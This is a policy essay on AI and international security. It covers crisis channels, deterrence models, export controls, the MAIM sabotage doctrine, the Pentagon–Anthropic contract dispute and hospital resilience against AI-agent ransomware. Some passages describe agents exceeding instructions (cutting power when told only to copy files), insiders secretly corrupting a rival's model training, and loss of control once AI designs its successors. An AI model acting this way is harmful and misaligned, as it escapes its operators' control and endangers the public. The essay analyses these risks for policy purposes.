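A calculation shows why the list of addresses matters more than the denial. Suppose Brevia's generals initially see a 50% chance that Arden attacked deliberately. An innocent Arden would send a denial in nine cases out of ten, but a guilty Arden would also do so in six out of ten. By Bayes' rule, the denial lowers the chance of a deliberate attack only to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.9), or 40%. Now suppose Arden also sends addresses that let Brevia stop the agent. An innocent Arden might do both in eight cases out of ten, but a guilty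 one in only one out of ten, because sharing the addresses would spoil its attack. The chance falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8), or about 11%.

The numbers are invented, and a cunning attacker might sacrifice one agent to protect another. But they illustrate why a good channel should carry information that would harm a liar to send, since messages containing it build the most confidence.

### Unanswered calls and intelligence gathering

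Critics reply that rivals cut off communication when they need it most. In August 2022 China cancelled several military dialogues with the United States to protest against House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. The new memorandum on military crisis communication could be suspended or ignored in the same way, even if both sides sign it.

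Supporters can answer that a call between ministers is a political event, so refusing it is a way to show anger. A technical channel between duty officers offers less opportunity for such a display. Arden and Brevia could agree in advance to keep the channel open even if they suspend other talks, to test it every week, and to acknowledge each message within fifteen minutes. An incident notice can also be useful without a reply, since Brevia's engineers can block the agent as soon as they read the list. None of this would help if Brevia's leaders ordered the duty officers to ignore the channel.

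Silence can also be informative. In February 2022 Ukraine used the Vienna Document to ask Russia why it was massing troops near the border. Russia did not explain within the 48 hours allowed, and invaded less than two weeks later. The procedure did not prevent the war, but Russia's silence gave other governments another reason to take the danger seriously. Silence is harder to interpret on a new channel, which may not yet be staffed around the clock.

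The suspicion that talks serve to gather intelligence is correct. Even a question about testing reveals what the questioner does not know. Bessent's remark that China would not talk if it were ahead also suggests he expects each side to look for an advantage. Governments can limit what they reveal by sending engineers with a fixed list of topics, by running parallel exercises instead of joint ones, and by sharing only what they can accept the other side's intelligence services knowing. They can also begin with information that helps the sender. For example, if Arden's information helps Brevia stop a runaway agent before the navy gets involved, Arden gains as much as Brevia.

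A greater danger is that the channel gives an attacker an excuse. Arden's intelligence service could deliberately break into the port, copy the ammunition schedule and then report an accident. It would also learn how quickly Brevia had noticed. Brevia can discourage this by requiring anyone who reports an accident to help stop the agent, pay for the damage and later explain what has changed to prevent a repetition. Arden might still accept those terms once to get the schedule, but nobody would believe its third report of an accident in a year.

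## The case for keeping the lead and deterring attack

Treaties, norms and hotlines all depend to some extent on a rival's good faith. The US government under President Donald Trump prefers to rely on better models, more computing power and the ability to retaliate against an attacker. In July 2026, Trump said of AI that "whoever wins that race is probably going to win" (Asia Times, 2026).

### Why supporters prefer an advantage to a promise

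A promise that nobody can check binds honest states more tightly than dishonest ones. Suppose two states, Arden and Brevia, promise to keep AI agents out of each other's power grids. Brevia has a free press and independent courts, so its spies would find it hard to break the promise for long, but Arden has neither. If Arden cheats, Brevia has given up a weapon and received nothing in return. Supporters of a technological lead conclude that Brevia should build the better agent and make sure Arden knows about it.

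American officials object more to new commitments, especially those from international bodies, than to restraint itself. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. On this view, existing law already settles what American forces may do, and further principles would slow them down without slowing anyone else. The argument is weakest where armies disagree about what existing law requires, as they do over autonomous weapons.

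A lead may also buy concessions, because the country ahead can offer or withhold things its rival wants. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in April 2026 that the United States was three to six months ahead of China, according to the Miami Herald's *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*. He also thought the American share of the world's computing power had risen from the 30s to the 50s in percentage terms, and cited studies projecting 70 or 80% within a few years. Computing power may be the more durable advantage, since most negotiations take longer than three to six months.

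### The Pentagon's strategy

The fullest official statement of this policy is the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), a memorandum that Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January. (The Trump administration uses "Department of War" for the Department of Defense.) Hegseth builds on an executive order of January 2025 that made it American policy to "sustain and enhance" the country's dominance in AI. He describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins".

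The memorandum sets up seven projects. In one, elite units and technology companies test new ways of fighting with AI. Another develops AI agents to help manage battles, from campaign planning to strikes, and a third is meant to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Hegseth also wants soldiers to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement not set by statute, and he lists testing and certification among the possible barriers. He accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how reliably a model does what people intend.

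This haste could undermine the policy's own purpose, because a weapon that fails does not deter attack. The Brevian procurement officer who used footage of local buses to test a targeting system would have to repeat the test with every new model, perhaps every month. Hegseth expects operators to find faults by using the systems and to report them within days. That is sensible for office software, but the first fault in a targeting system may kill people.

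In May, Hegseth called the discussions with China about guardrails productive and added that "it's also our job to run the fastest" (Mitchell, 2026, *Hegseth*).

### Deterring an attack by an AI agent

Deterrence by punishment relies on the harm an attacker expects to suffer afterwards. Deterrence by denial relies on convincing the attacker that the attack will fail. A simple model shows how they combine. Arden should hold back if

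*a* × *r* × *L* > *s* × *G*

where *a* is the chance that Brevia identifies Arden as the attacker, *r* is the chance that Brevia then retaliates, *L* is what retaliation would cost Arden, *s* is the chance that the attack succeeds, and *G* is what Arden gains if it does.

Suppose an attack by Arden is certain to black out Brevia's capital, and the blackout is worth 10 to Arden. Brevia has a 50% chance of identifying Arden as the attacker. If it does, it has a 60% chance of retaliating, which would do damage worth 50. Arden's expected loss is 0.5 × 0.6 × 50, or 15, so it does not attack. If Arden instead uses an AI agent on rented servers, Brevia's chance of identifying it drops to 25%. The expected loss falls to 7.5, and the attack becomes worthwhile. Brevia could try to restore deterrence by threatening damage of more than 67, but the larger the threat, the less likely Arden is to believe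 it.

Better defences solve Brevia's problem more cheaply. If separate networks and up-to-date patches cut the attack's chance of success to one half, Arden's expected gain falls to 5, and the original threat is enough to deter Arden again, even though Brevia is no better at attribution.

Attribution alone is not enough for the threat of punishment to deter Arden. Arden must also know roughly which acts would bring retaliation, have something to lose, and control its own agent. If the agent cuts the power when its instructions were only to copy files, no threat could have prevented the blackout, because nobody in Arden decided to cause it. A threat could still make Arden more careful about which agents it releases.

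Supporters of deterrence can point to some success. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, observe that no cyberattack has taken down the US power grid, even though American generals have only hinted at how they would respond to one. But some rivals may have lacked the ability or had no reason to try, so the absence of such an attack does not prove that deterrence worked.

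Deterrence by denial doesn't require identifying the attacker, but it does require defenders to keep up with attackers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that operators of critical infrastructure are often slow to install patches. AI also makes it easier to attack repeatedly. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 20 independent attempts have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. However, each failed attempt leaves evidence that makes the attacker easier to identify.

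### Keeping chips and models from rivals

Export controls are meant to weaken a rival before it can attack. In 2019, the United States got the Dutch company ASML to stop selling its most advanced chipmaking machines to China. It banned exports of high-end Nvidia chips to China in October 2022, and a year later extended its chipmaking restrictions to some older machines. Asia Times reports that Chinese companies responded by buying second-hand machines, importing chips through smugglers and shell companies, and training models in data centres in Southeast Asia.

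Controls of this kind depend on a supply chain with few producers and on officials who can find out where the chips go. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to license sales, track each advanced chip and require technology that verifies its location. A government must also protect the models themselves, because a rival that steals a finished model doesn't need to train one. A rival that cannot steal a model may still learn from it through distillation, which means training a new model on the output of a better one. Bessent said in July that the administration was finding evidence that Chinese models were built on American ones.

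Chip controls do little against an attack that is already possible. Training a leading model takes enormous computing power, but running one takes far less, and Arden's agent can use rented servers in Corland. A government also cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Controls are more useful for delaying the next generation of models, and defenders gain from the delay only if they use it to fix their systems.

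Chinese state media describe the same controls as containment. *Global Times*, a newspaper under the Communist Party's *People's Daily*, argued in July 2026 that Washington no longer expects to eliminate China as a competitor and is trying to prolong its own advantage. It called America's "panic" understandable because Chinese open-weight models had improved so quickly. In public, China's leaders talk more about access to AI than about winning. Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation in July 2025 and warned against letting a few countries and companies monopolise the technology. A year later, China announced AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South.

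Some prominent Chinese figures doubt that having the biggest AI model matters most. Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, thinks China's advantage lies in its many factories and cost-conscious business owners. Chinese commentators widely expect tighter controls to make Chinese companies more self-sufficient. If they are right, the United States loses bargaining power when it tightens controls. But these are public arguments by the party press and people outside government, and they reveal little about what China's military intends.

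The two sides also gave opposite explanations for the talks. Bessent doubted that China would be talking if it were ahead, while Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted talks because it feared falling behind. If China does not believe the United States is ahead, the lead gives Washington little leverage.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang apply deterrence to the development of AI itself. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time. They consider a country about to gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. That country might be able to invent weapons faster than anyone could respond, and even make its rivals' nuclear forces useless. Its rivals could not trust it to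 hold back, so they would threaten to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The three call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction (MAD) in nuclear strategy.

Any state with the means could carry out the sabotage, above all the United States and China. A state would start by spying. If it found a dangerous project, an insider might tamper with the model, or hackers might secretly corrupt its training so that the finished system performed poorly. Open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply would come next, followed by missile strikes on the data centre and, in the worst case, wider hostilities.

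The main threshold is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement and design their own successors. At that point a small lead could quickly become decisive. The developers might also lose control of the resulting systems, and that loss of control would threaten their allies as much as their enemies.

Supporters of MAIM argue that it should be stable because large AI projects are easy to damage. The data centres are enormous and give off too much heat to bury easily, the supply of advanced chips is fragile, and security at most AI companies is lax. Protecting all of this would take so long that the country doing it would fall behind. Neither side would therefore have much reason to begin a secret attempt to build superintelligence, since it could not expect to finish. Governments could make the arrangement safer by telling each other how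 they would respond to particular acts, building data centres far from cities, and gradually adding inspections.

MAIM deters more by denial than by punishment. Sabotage can ruin a training run even if the victim never learns who did it, so the threat does not depend on attribution. But the plan fits poorly with the voluntary norms for cyberspace. A power station that supplies a data centre may also supply a hospital, and a state that disabled it could violate the norm on critical infrastructure.

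MAIM also conflicts with American policy. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang support export controls and want the United States to stay competitive, but they reject a bid for monopoly because rivals would sabotage it. They also reject a moratorium on advanced AI, which they think states could not verify or enforce. Hegseth's strategy of "AI dominance" is mostly about today's military software, but a Chinese analyst could easily see it as the kind of bid that rivals should resist under MAIM.

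Hendrycks and Khoja answered the main critics in September 2025, in a magazine that Hendrycks edits and his centre funds. They report David Abecassis's objection that a recursion, in which AI systems take over AI research, might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could react. They reply that most projections allow months or years, and that deterrence has never needed an exact threshold. They draw a comparison with cyberattacks on the grid, but it is less reassuring than they suggest, because a vague threshold is harder to respect when outsiders can't see who has crossed it. Everyone can see a blackout, but only people inside a company know whether its AI systems are doing half the research or all of it.

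Jason Ross Arnold similarly warns that states may not be able to observe a rival's progress and could be surprised by a sudden advance. A state might also protect its data centres so well that hackers could not reach them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is otherwise sympathetic to deterrence, points out that this would leave only the threat of missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that such protection would be slow and expensive, and would show rivals that the country was making a bid for dominance. They may be right, but the country's rivals would then have to choose between bombing a data centre and giving way. Ordinary security against thieves and terrorists could also look like preparation for such a bid.

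States might also strike too early. Iskander Rehman of the RAND Corporation and colleagues argue that poor intelligence could lead a government to attack a project that was nowhere near superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja agree, but they blame the race and think that agreed steps and inspections would make such a mistake less likely. This is a fair defence of the steps and inspections, but it does not show that governments would be safer if they openly accepted sabotage as legitimate, which might make them quicker to try it.

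Rehman and colleagues also doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone, since a country would lose its project whether it stopped voluntarily or was sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat would push developers towards less risky methods and force them to spend money on protection. This benefit is smaller than preventing the race, and the added protection would make sabotage harder.

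### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Private companies build the models behind America's lead and can attach conditions to their use. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for defence customers allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn the Pentagon asked the company to accept "all lawful uses" instead, and Hegseth's January memorandum required similar wording in every AI contract.

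The Pentagon mainly argued that elected leaders and their commanders, not suppliers, decide how the country fights. Its spokesman Sean Parnell said it would not let "ANY company dictate the terms" of its operational decisions, as Common Dreams reported. Officials also worried about reliability, and Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. He later said Anthropic had told the Pentagon it would need to call the company in real time for an exception to either restriction, which would be impractical for an officer facing incoming missiles.

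Anthropic shared much of the Pentagon's outlook. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei, its chief executive, wrote of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies. But he argued that leading AI systems were "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). Anthropic also believed that a promise to stay within the law would protect Americans too little from surveillance, because AI allows forms of it that existing law was not written to address. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

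On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with it. Within hours, OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*).

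The courts have since reached different conclusions, partly because the Pentagon had used two laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most points (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and that the first law, from 2010, did not support the designation. The evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Lin also noted that the day after Hegseth formally declared the company a risk, Michael had emailed Amodei about a contract, saying "we are very close here". She stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose its suppliers.

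In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under a 2018 law by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon "had ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority also accepted that the model's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's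 *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Lin's ruling remained in effect after the appeals court's decision, but it does not remove the designation under the 2018 law.

The Pentagon had a good case for choosing another supplier, but a weaker one for calling Anthropic a potential saboteur. Anthropic's limits on use were hard to verify because the company could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. The limits also bound only the supplier that insisted on them, and supporters of keeping a lead make the same complaint about treaties. Still, the Pentagon allowed itself up to 180 days to remove Claude from its systems, so it could not quickly replace Claude even though it had other suppliers to choose from.

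## The case for societal resilience

Deterrence fails against an attacker with nothing to lose, and a lead in AI does not stop a criminal gang that uses an older model. Advocates of societal resilience therefore want hospitals, water companies and households to suffer less harm when attacks happen. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest argument for this approach. It draws a comparison with road traffic in Britain, where speed limits and safety campaigns helped reduce pedestrian deaths while the number of people who could drive kept growing.

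### Why control gets harder

Most proposals for making advanced AI safer would change what it can do or who can use it. For example, a developer might train a model to refuse requests for malware, or sell access only to approved customers. This is easiest while there are few developers. In 2020, the computing power to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later, the company Mosaic offered similar performance for a tenth of that, and by 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3. A government that wanted to control every model above a fixed level of ability would have to supervise ever smaller firms and perhaps eventually private citizens. Bernardi and colleagues consider this impractical and undesirable.

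Controls also fail in different ways. Some developers release models without safeguards, small teams can cheaply strip safeguards from open-weight models, and thieves can steal models that companies keep private. Controls that work may also hinder good uses. For example, a model that refuses to look for flaws in hospital software can't help the hospital's own engineers find them.

Bernardi and colleagues therefore recommend adaptation, which means reducing the expected harm from an AI capability while taking its existence and spread as given. They borrow the distinction between controls and adaptation from climate policy, where governments both cut emissions and prepare for the warming that happens anyway. They want adaptation alongside controls, which can give society time to adapt. Their argument is strongest for capabilities that many people already have. If only two or three companies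 can build a dangerous model, controlling it may still take less effort than adapting to it.

### From use to harm

Bernardi and colleagues describe a chain of five steps. Someone develops an AI capability, it spreads to users, one of them uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and the harm has a wider impact. Adaptation deals with the last three steps. Society can avoid the dangerous use, defend against the initial harm, or remedy the harm before its impact grows.

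Suppose the northern region of Brevia has four hospitals on one computer network, each with 250 inpatients. A criminal gang downloads an open-weight model and tells its AI agents to spread ransomware. Late one Friday, an agent logs in with a password stolen from a hospital IT supplier. Copies of the agent spread through all four hospitals at once, delete the backups they can reach, and lock the patient records at four in the morning. The gang's attack is the use, the locked records are the initial harm, and the impact includes delayed operations, deaths and the cost of repairs.

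To avoid the attack, Brevia could have worked with foreign police to make the gang expect prison. The hospitals could have defended themselves by requiring suppliers to log in with more than a password. Once the records are locked, only remedies are left, such as restoring the data or moving patients. The line between defence and remedy depends on which event counts as the initial harm. If the harm begins with the first infected computer, any measure that stops the ransomware from spreading is a remedy.

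Societies have to keep preparing because AI capabilities keep changing. Bernardi and colleagues propose a cycle of three steps: assess the risks, choose responses, then carry them out and measure whether they work. Brevia's hospitals could begin by hiring testers to find out how far an AI agent can get starting from a supplier's account. They could then compare the cost of separating their networks with the cost of replacing old servers. After making the changes, they could rehearse a recovery. If it took nine days instead of the planned three, they would start the cycle again. Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" to mean the capacity to keep repeating this cycle, which is narrower than the usual meaning.

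Bengio and colleagues sort resilience measures by function instead, and give examples for cyberattacks.

| Function | Purpose | Measures against cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Resist | Make an attack less likely or less severe | Multi-factor authentication, regular checks for vulnerabilities |
| Absorb | Keep vital services running during an attack | Network segmentation, automatic shutdown of infected systems, backup infrastructure |
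| Recover | Return to normal | Rebuilding systems from offline backups without paying a ransom |
| Adapt | Reduce the harm from future attacks | Incentives to invest in security, incident reporting |

The four functions match the chain only roughly. Resistance covers most of avoidance and defence, while absorption and recovery are mostly remedies. Adaptation here means learning from one attack before the next. A hospital manager would probably find the functions easier to use, because they follow the order in which an attack unfolds. The chain is more useful to a government, which can also act against the gang.

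### Five preparations in four hospitals

Hospitals are a good test of these ideas because researchers have measured what ransomware does to patients. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) studied attacks on American hospitals using claims data from Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mainly covers older people. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), the number of patients treated fell by 17–24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks. In-hospital deaths rose by 34–38% among patients already admitted when the attack began. The attacks occurred between 2016 and 2021, before AI agents could have carried them out. AI does not change what a hospital can do without its records, but it could let one gang attack more hospitals at once.

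**Network segmentation** divides a network into parts with guarded connections between them, which limits how many patients an attack reaches. If 3% of Brevia's 1,000 inpatients would normally die in hospital, a 35% increase would raise the number of deaths from 30 to about 40. If segmentation confined the ransomware to one hospital with 250 inpatients, the same increase would mean two or three extra deaths instead of ten. Both estimates are probably too high, because they assume that the American figure of 35% applies to patients of all ages in Brevia, but the ratio between them would stay the same. Segmentation can slow doctors' daily work, because those who move between hospitals may have to log in again or wait for a scan.

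**Offline backups** shorten the disruption. An agent with administrator rights can delete any copy it can reach over the network, so at least one copy has to be disconnected. The hospitals also need to know which copy is clean, since the agent may have been in their systems for weeks. Healthcare Innovation's *Refusing to Pay the Ransom* describes how Sky Lakes, a hospital in Oregon, recovered without paying. Outside specialists worked out when the attack began, and the hospital restored its systems from a backup made before then.

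The order of recovery matters too. If Brevia's technicians can restore 20 servers a day, restoring all 200 will take ten days. But if they know in advance which 30 servers the laboratories, pharmacies and emergency departments need, they can restore those first, and these services can reopen on the second day.

Sophos' *The impact of compromised backups on ransomware outcomes*, a survey of organisations in many industries, found that recovery cost eight times as much when attackers had compromised the backups. Sophos sells security products, and organisations that protect their backups are probably better prepared in other ways, so backups may not explain the whole difference. Backups also cannot undo the harm when attackers publish stolen data, as one gang did with intimate photographs of breast cancer patients from a hospital network in Pennsylvania.

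**Manual procedures** determine how safely staff can work in the meantime. Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, reviewed 59 studies from 13 countries and collected accounts from social media. When call alarms failed, nurses gave patients bells and whistles. Clinicians reconstructed chemotherapy doses from memory. If staff missed an allergy at admission, they were unlikely to discover it later on the ward. Junior doctors who had trained entirely on digital systems found working on paper especially hard.

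Brevia's hospitals could prevent some of this by printing every patient's allergies, medicines and doses each evening, and by making each ward work on paper for one shift a year. That would take staff time but little money. But paper cannot replace a radiotherapy machine or show a surgeon last month's scan, so the hospitals would still have to move some patients.

**Mutual aid** means that neighbouring hospitals take patients from a hospital under attack, under an agreement made beforehand. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) examines two emergency departments next to a group of hospitals that was under attack for a month. Visits rose about 15%, from 6,114 before the attack to 7,039 during the attack and recovery, and more patients left without seeing a doctor.

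Studies disagree about whether this extra load kills people. In an earlier version of the Medicare study, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay found that neighbouring hospitals absorbed most of the displaced patients with no increase in deaths among those they admitted. Straw and colleagues cite a study of cardiac arrests at hospitals near one that was attacked, which found that survival with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5%. That study covers a single attack and a condition in which minutes matter. Both findings can be true, because most patients can safely wait longer or travel further but a few cannot.

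Mutual aid works only if neighbouring hospitals are still running. Suppose each of Brevia's four hospitals normally sees 200 emergency patients a day, and an attacked hospital loses 20% of them. An attack on one hospital sends 40 patients a day to the other three, or about 13 each. If the agents attack three hospitals, the fourth receives 120 extra patients, an increase of 60%. Segmentation therefore protects the neighbours' capacity to help as well as their data. Distance also limits mutual aid. According to the review, the nearest unaffected hospital was four to seven times further away for rural victims than for urban ones.

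**Public communication** influences where patients go. On Saturday morning, the region should announce which emergency departments are open, what to do about appointments and prescriptions, and when the next update will come. It should use local radio and government text messages, because the hospitals' phones and websites may be down. Straw and colleagues describe a woman who was 38 weeks pregnant and showing signs of labour who could not reach her birth centre. A notice with another centre's number would have helped her. The region should also say what it does not know, such as whether the gang stole records.

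These studies measure the damage from attacks much better than the value of preparation. The review catalogues harms but does not compare prepared hospitals with unprepared ones. Hospitals also don't always tell the authorities about attacks. *Cyberattacks on hospitals have disrupted patient care 65 times since 2022* (Van Alstin, 2026) reports that an American industry group found some incidents only through news reports and announcements. A health ministry could learn a great deal by recording, for every attack, how long each department was down and which of the five preparations the hospital had made.

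### Help for small operators

Even a well-prepared hospital can close if its water supply fails. Most hospitals can operate for two to four hours without water, according to *Research-Driven Resilience* (Corman, 2026). Joshua Corman runs UnDisruptable27, a project of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. The project aims to keep water flowing to hospitals even if a foreign military hacks the utility. The United States has about 53,000 community water systems, and only about 420 belong to the industry's centre for sharing information about threats. At the smallest systems, the superintendent may also maintain the grounds and handle IT.

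The project assumes that a determined attacker will get in, and concentrates on limiting the damage. An attacker can, for instance, open and close valves rapidly to create a pressure wave that bursts a water main. A mechanical pressure arrestor prevents this and is not connected to any network, so no AI agent can switch it off. IST brings the utility, the hospital and local officials together to talk through an attack, then helps engineers choose such devices and can help pay for them.

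Corman told Congress in May 2026 that the project was midway through its pilots. One town had just identified five engineering fixes, but he gave no measurements of how much safer any town had become. Expanding the project nationwide would also be expensive. In 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology announced $3.2 million in additional funding over two years, and the project plans to work with a dozen communities. That is about $270,000 per community. At that rate, covering the country's 6,000 hospital towns would cost $1.6 billion, though later towns should be cheaper because the project has already paid to develop the method.

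Free advice seems to achieve less. The Cyber Readiness Institute's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support* describes a two-year pilot that offered free training to up to 200 small and medium-sized utilities. Corman quotes the institute's conclusion that free resources alone "rarely translate into operational improvements".

The Institute for Security and Technology started a broader effort in September 2026, the *Fragile Foundations Sprint* (2026), to help small operators of power, water, health and other vital services deal with AI-enabled attacks. It runs until 10 December, and the organisers will publish findings afterwards. They expect few of these operators to use AI for defence. Instead, they suggest disconnecting equipment that nobody can protect and rehearsing a "Day Without Internet" on which staff run everything by hand.

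### European law and Nordic preparedness

The European Union relies more on legal duties. Its NIS2 directive requires larger hospitals, power companies and water suppliers to manage cyber risks, including through backups and crisis plans. They must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident and send a fuller report within 72. Member states had until October 2024 to write these rules into national law, but in May 2025 the European Commission was still pressing 19 of the 27 to finish.

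Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required companies that make software and connected devices to report within 24 hours any vulnerability in their products that they know attackers are exploiting. From December 2027, they must also design new products securely and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. If Brevia were in the EU, the act would cover its hospitals' routers but not their infusion pumps, because medical devices come under a separate law. It is too early to measure the act's effect, since its main duties have not begun.

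Nordic governments also prepare the public. In November 2024, Sweden sent more than five million households a brochure on getting through a crisis or war, which advised them to prepare to manage for a week without help. Finland's National Emergency Supply Agency maintains reserves of essentials such as fuel and grain, and the country requires drug companies to keep months of stock of important medicines. These measures would help in Brevia's attack, although neither country designed them for AI. Straw and colleagues found that some patients ran out of asthma medicine and other drugs when ransomware stopped electronic prescriptions, and a household with a week's supply can wait for the system to return.

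Governments can count brochures, stockpiles and households with a battery radio, but those counts do not measure how many lives the preparations would save. *The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes indicators of how vulnerable a society is to advanced AI and how well it can cope and adapt. These could show which regions are badly prepared. To find out whether preparation works, a government would still have to compare how prepared and unprepared places fared in real attacks or realistic exercises. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence of effectiveness for most resilience measures against AI risks.

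### Whether resilience comes too late

AI models improve within months, while water equipment stays in service for decades. AI may also leave operators less time to install patches. Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to act on the dangers of smoking, even after those dangers were widely known. Critics can reasonably conclude that a programme to rebuild infrastructure will finish after the attacks it was meant to prevent.

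The objection is right about rebuilding systems but weaker about preparation in general. Brevia's hospitals could print medicine lists this week, disconnect a backup this month and agree on mutual aid by the spring. Segmenting the network might take a year or two, and replacing every old device could take ten. A government that starts with the quick measures gets some protection early, and it can use controls on the most dangerous models to gain time for the slower measures. Delay is a more serious problem where a single attack could do irreversible damage, because defenders can measure how their defences performed and correct them only if they survive the first attack.

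### Who should pay

Under a policy of resilience, a hospital pays to protect itself from a danger that others created. A gang that attacks the hospital faces no penalty unless the police catch it, and AI developers bear only part of the risk their models pose. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) argues that companies that use AI agents also make society more vulnerable, and explores ways to assess what these companies contribute to its resilience.

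Leaving victims to pay is inefficient as well as unfair. Suppose network segmentation costs a Brevian hospital $300,000 a year and saves it $200,000 in expected losses, while saving patients and neighbouring hospitals another $400,000. The hospital would lose money by buying it, even though the total benefit to the region, $600,000, is twice the cost. A water company faces the same problem if its pressure arrestors mainly benefit a nearby hospital.

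Governments can correct this with subsidies, by making software companies liable for careless design, or by requiring insurance that costs less for well-prepared operators. The Cyber Resilience Act moves some of the cost to manufacturers. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes a coalition of private companies to help secure municipal water systems and electric utilities. Funding so far is small. Britain's AI Security Institute has awarded up to £4 million in grants for protecting societal systems, while private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024. In May 2026, Corman reported that the main US grant programme for state and local cybersecurity had no new money.

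The objection is therefore a good reason to change who pays, but not to leave the hospitals unprepared. Leaving them unprepared would harm patients, some more than others. McGlave and colleagues found that the rise in deaths was largest among Black patients and in the most severe attacks.

### Weapons and nuclear crises

Shelters, generators and well-supplied trauma wards can save people after an attack by autonomous weapons, but they cannot stop the attack or make the weapons distinguish civilians from combatants. A nuclear strike would leave little to remedy, so any useful measure has to come much earlier, before anyone launches.

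Bernardi and colleagues' adaptation framework includes, as one example of defence, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2023 to require human control over nuclear launches. But counting this bill as adaptation stretches the term to include the rules that supporters of treaties and norms already want. A country can pass such a law to control its own forces, but the law cannot protect it from a rival's launch system.

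Civilian resilience can still help a government avoid a war. If Brevia's hospitals stay open and engineers restore the power within hours, its leaders face less pressure to retaliate immediately and can spend the weekend checking whether the ransomware came from Arden or from a gang. This helps in a crisis that began with a cyberattack, but not once Brevia's early-warning system reports missiles that will land in fifteen minutes.

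## The case for giving defenders the strongest AI first

Most resilience measures limit the damage from flaws that attackers already know how to use. Some AI developers want to act earlier by giving vetted defenders their best hacking models before the public gets them, so that defenders can patch flaws before attackers find them. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and OpenAI runs a similar scheme.

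The same hacking skill serves attackers and defenders, so it matters a great deal who has it first. Anthropic warned in its launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that such skill would soon reach people with no commitment to using it safely. In June, it wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

Suppose the firm that makes Brevia's grid-control software gets such a model in April and Arden's intelligence service gets one in November. The firm then has seven months to fix the flaws that Arden's agent would need. Its patches would also protect every other customer who installs them, even those who never had access to the model.

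### From vetting to wider release

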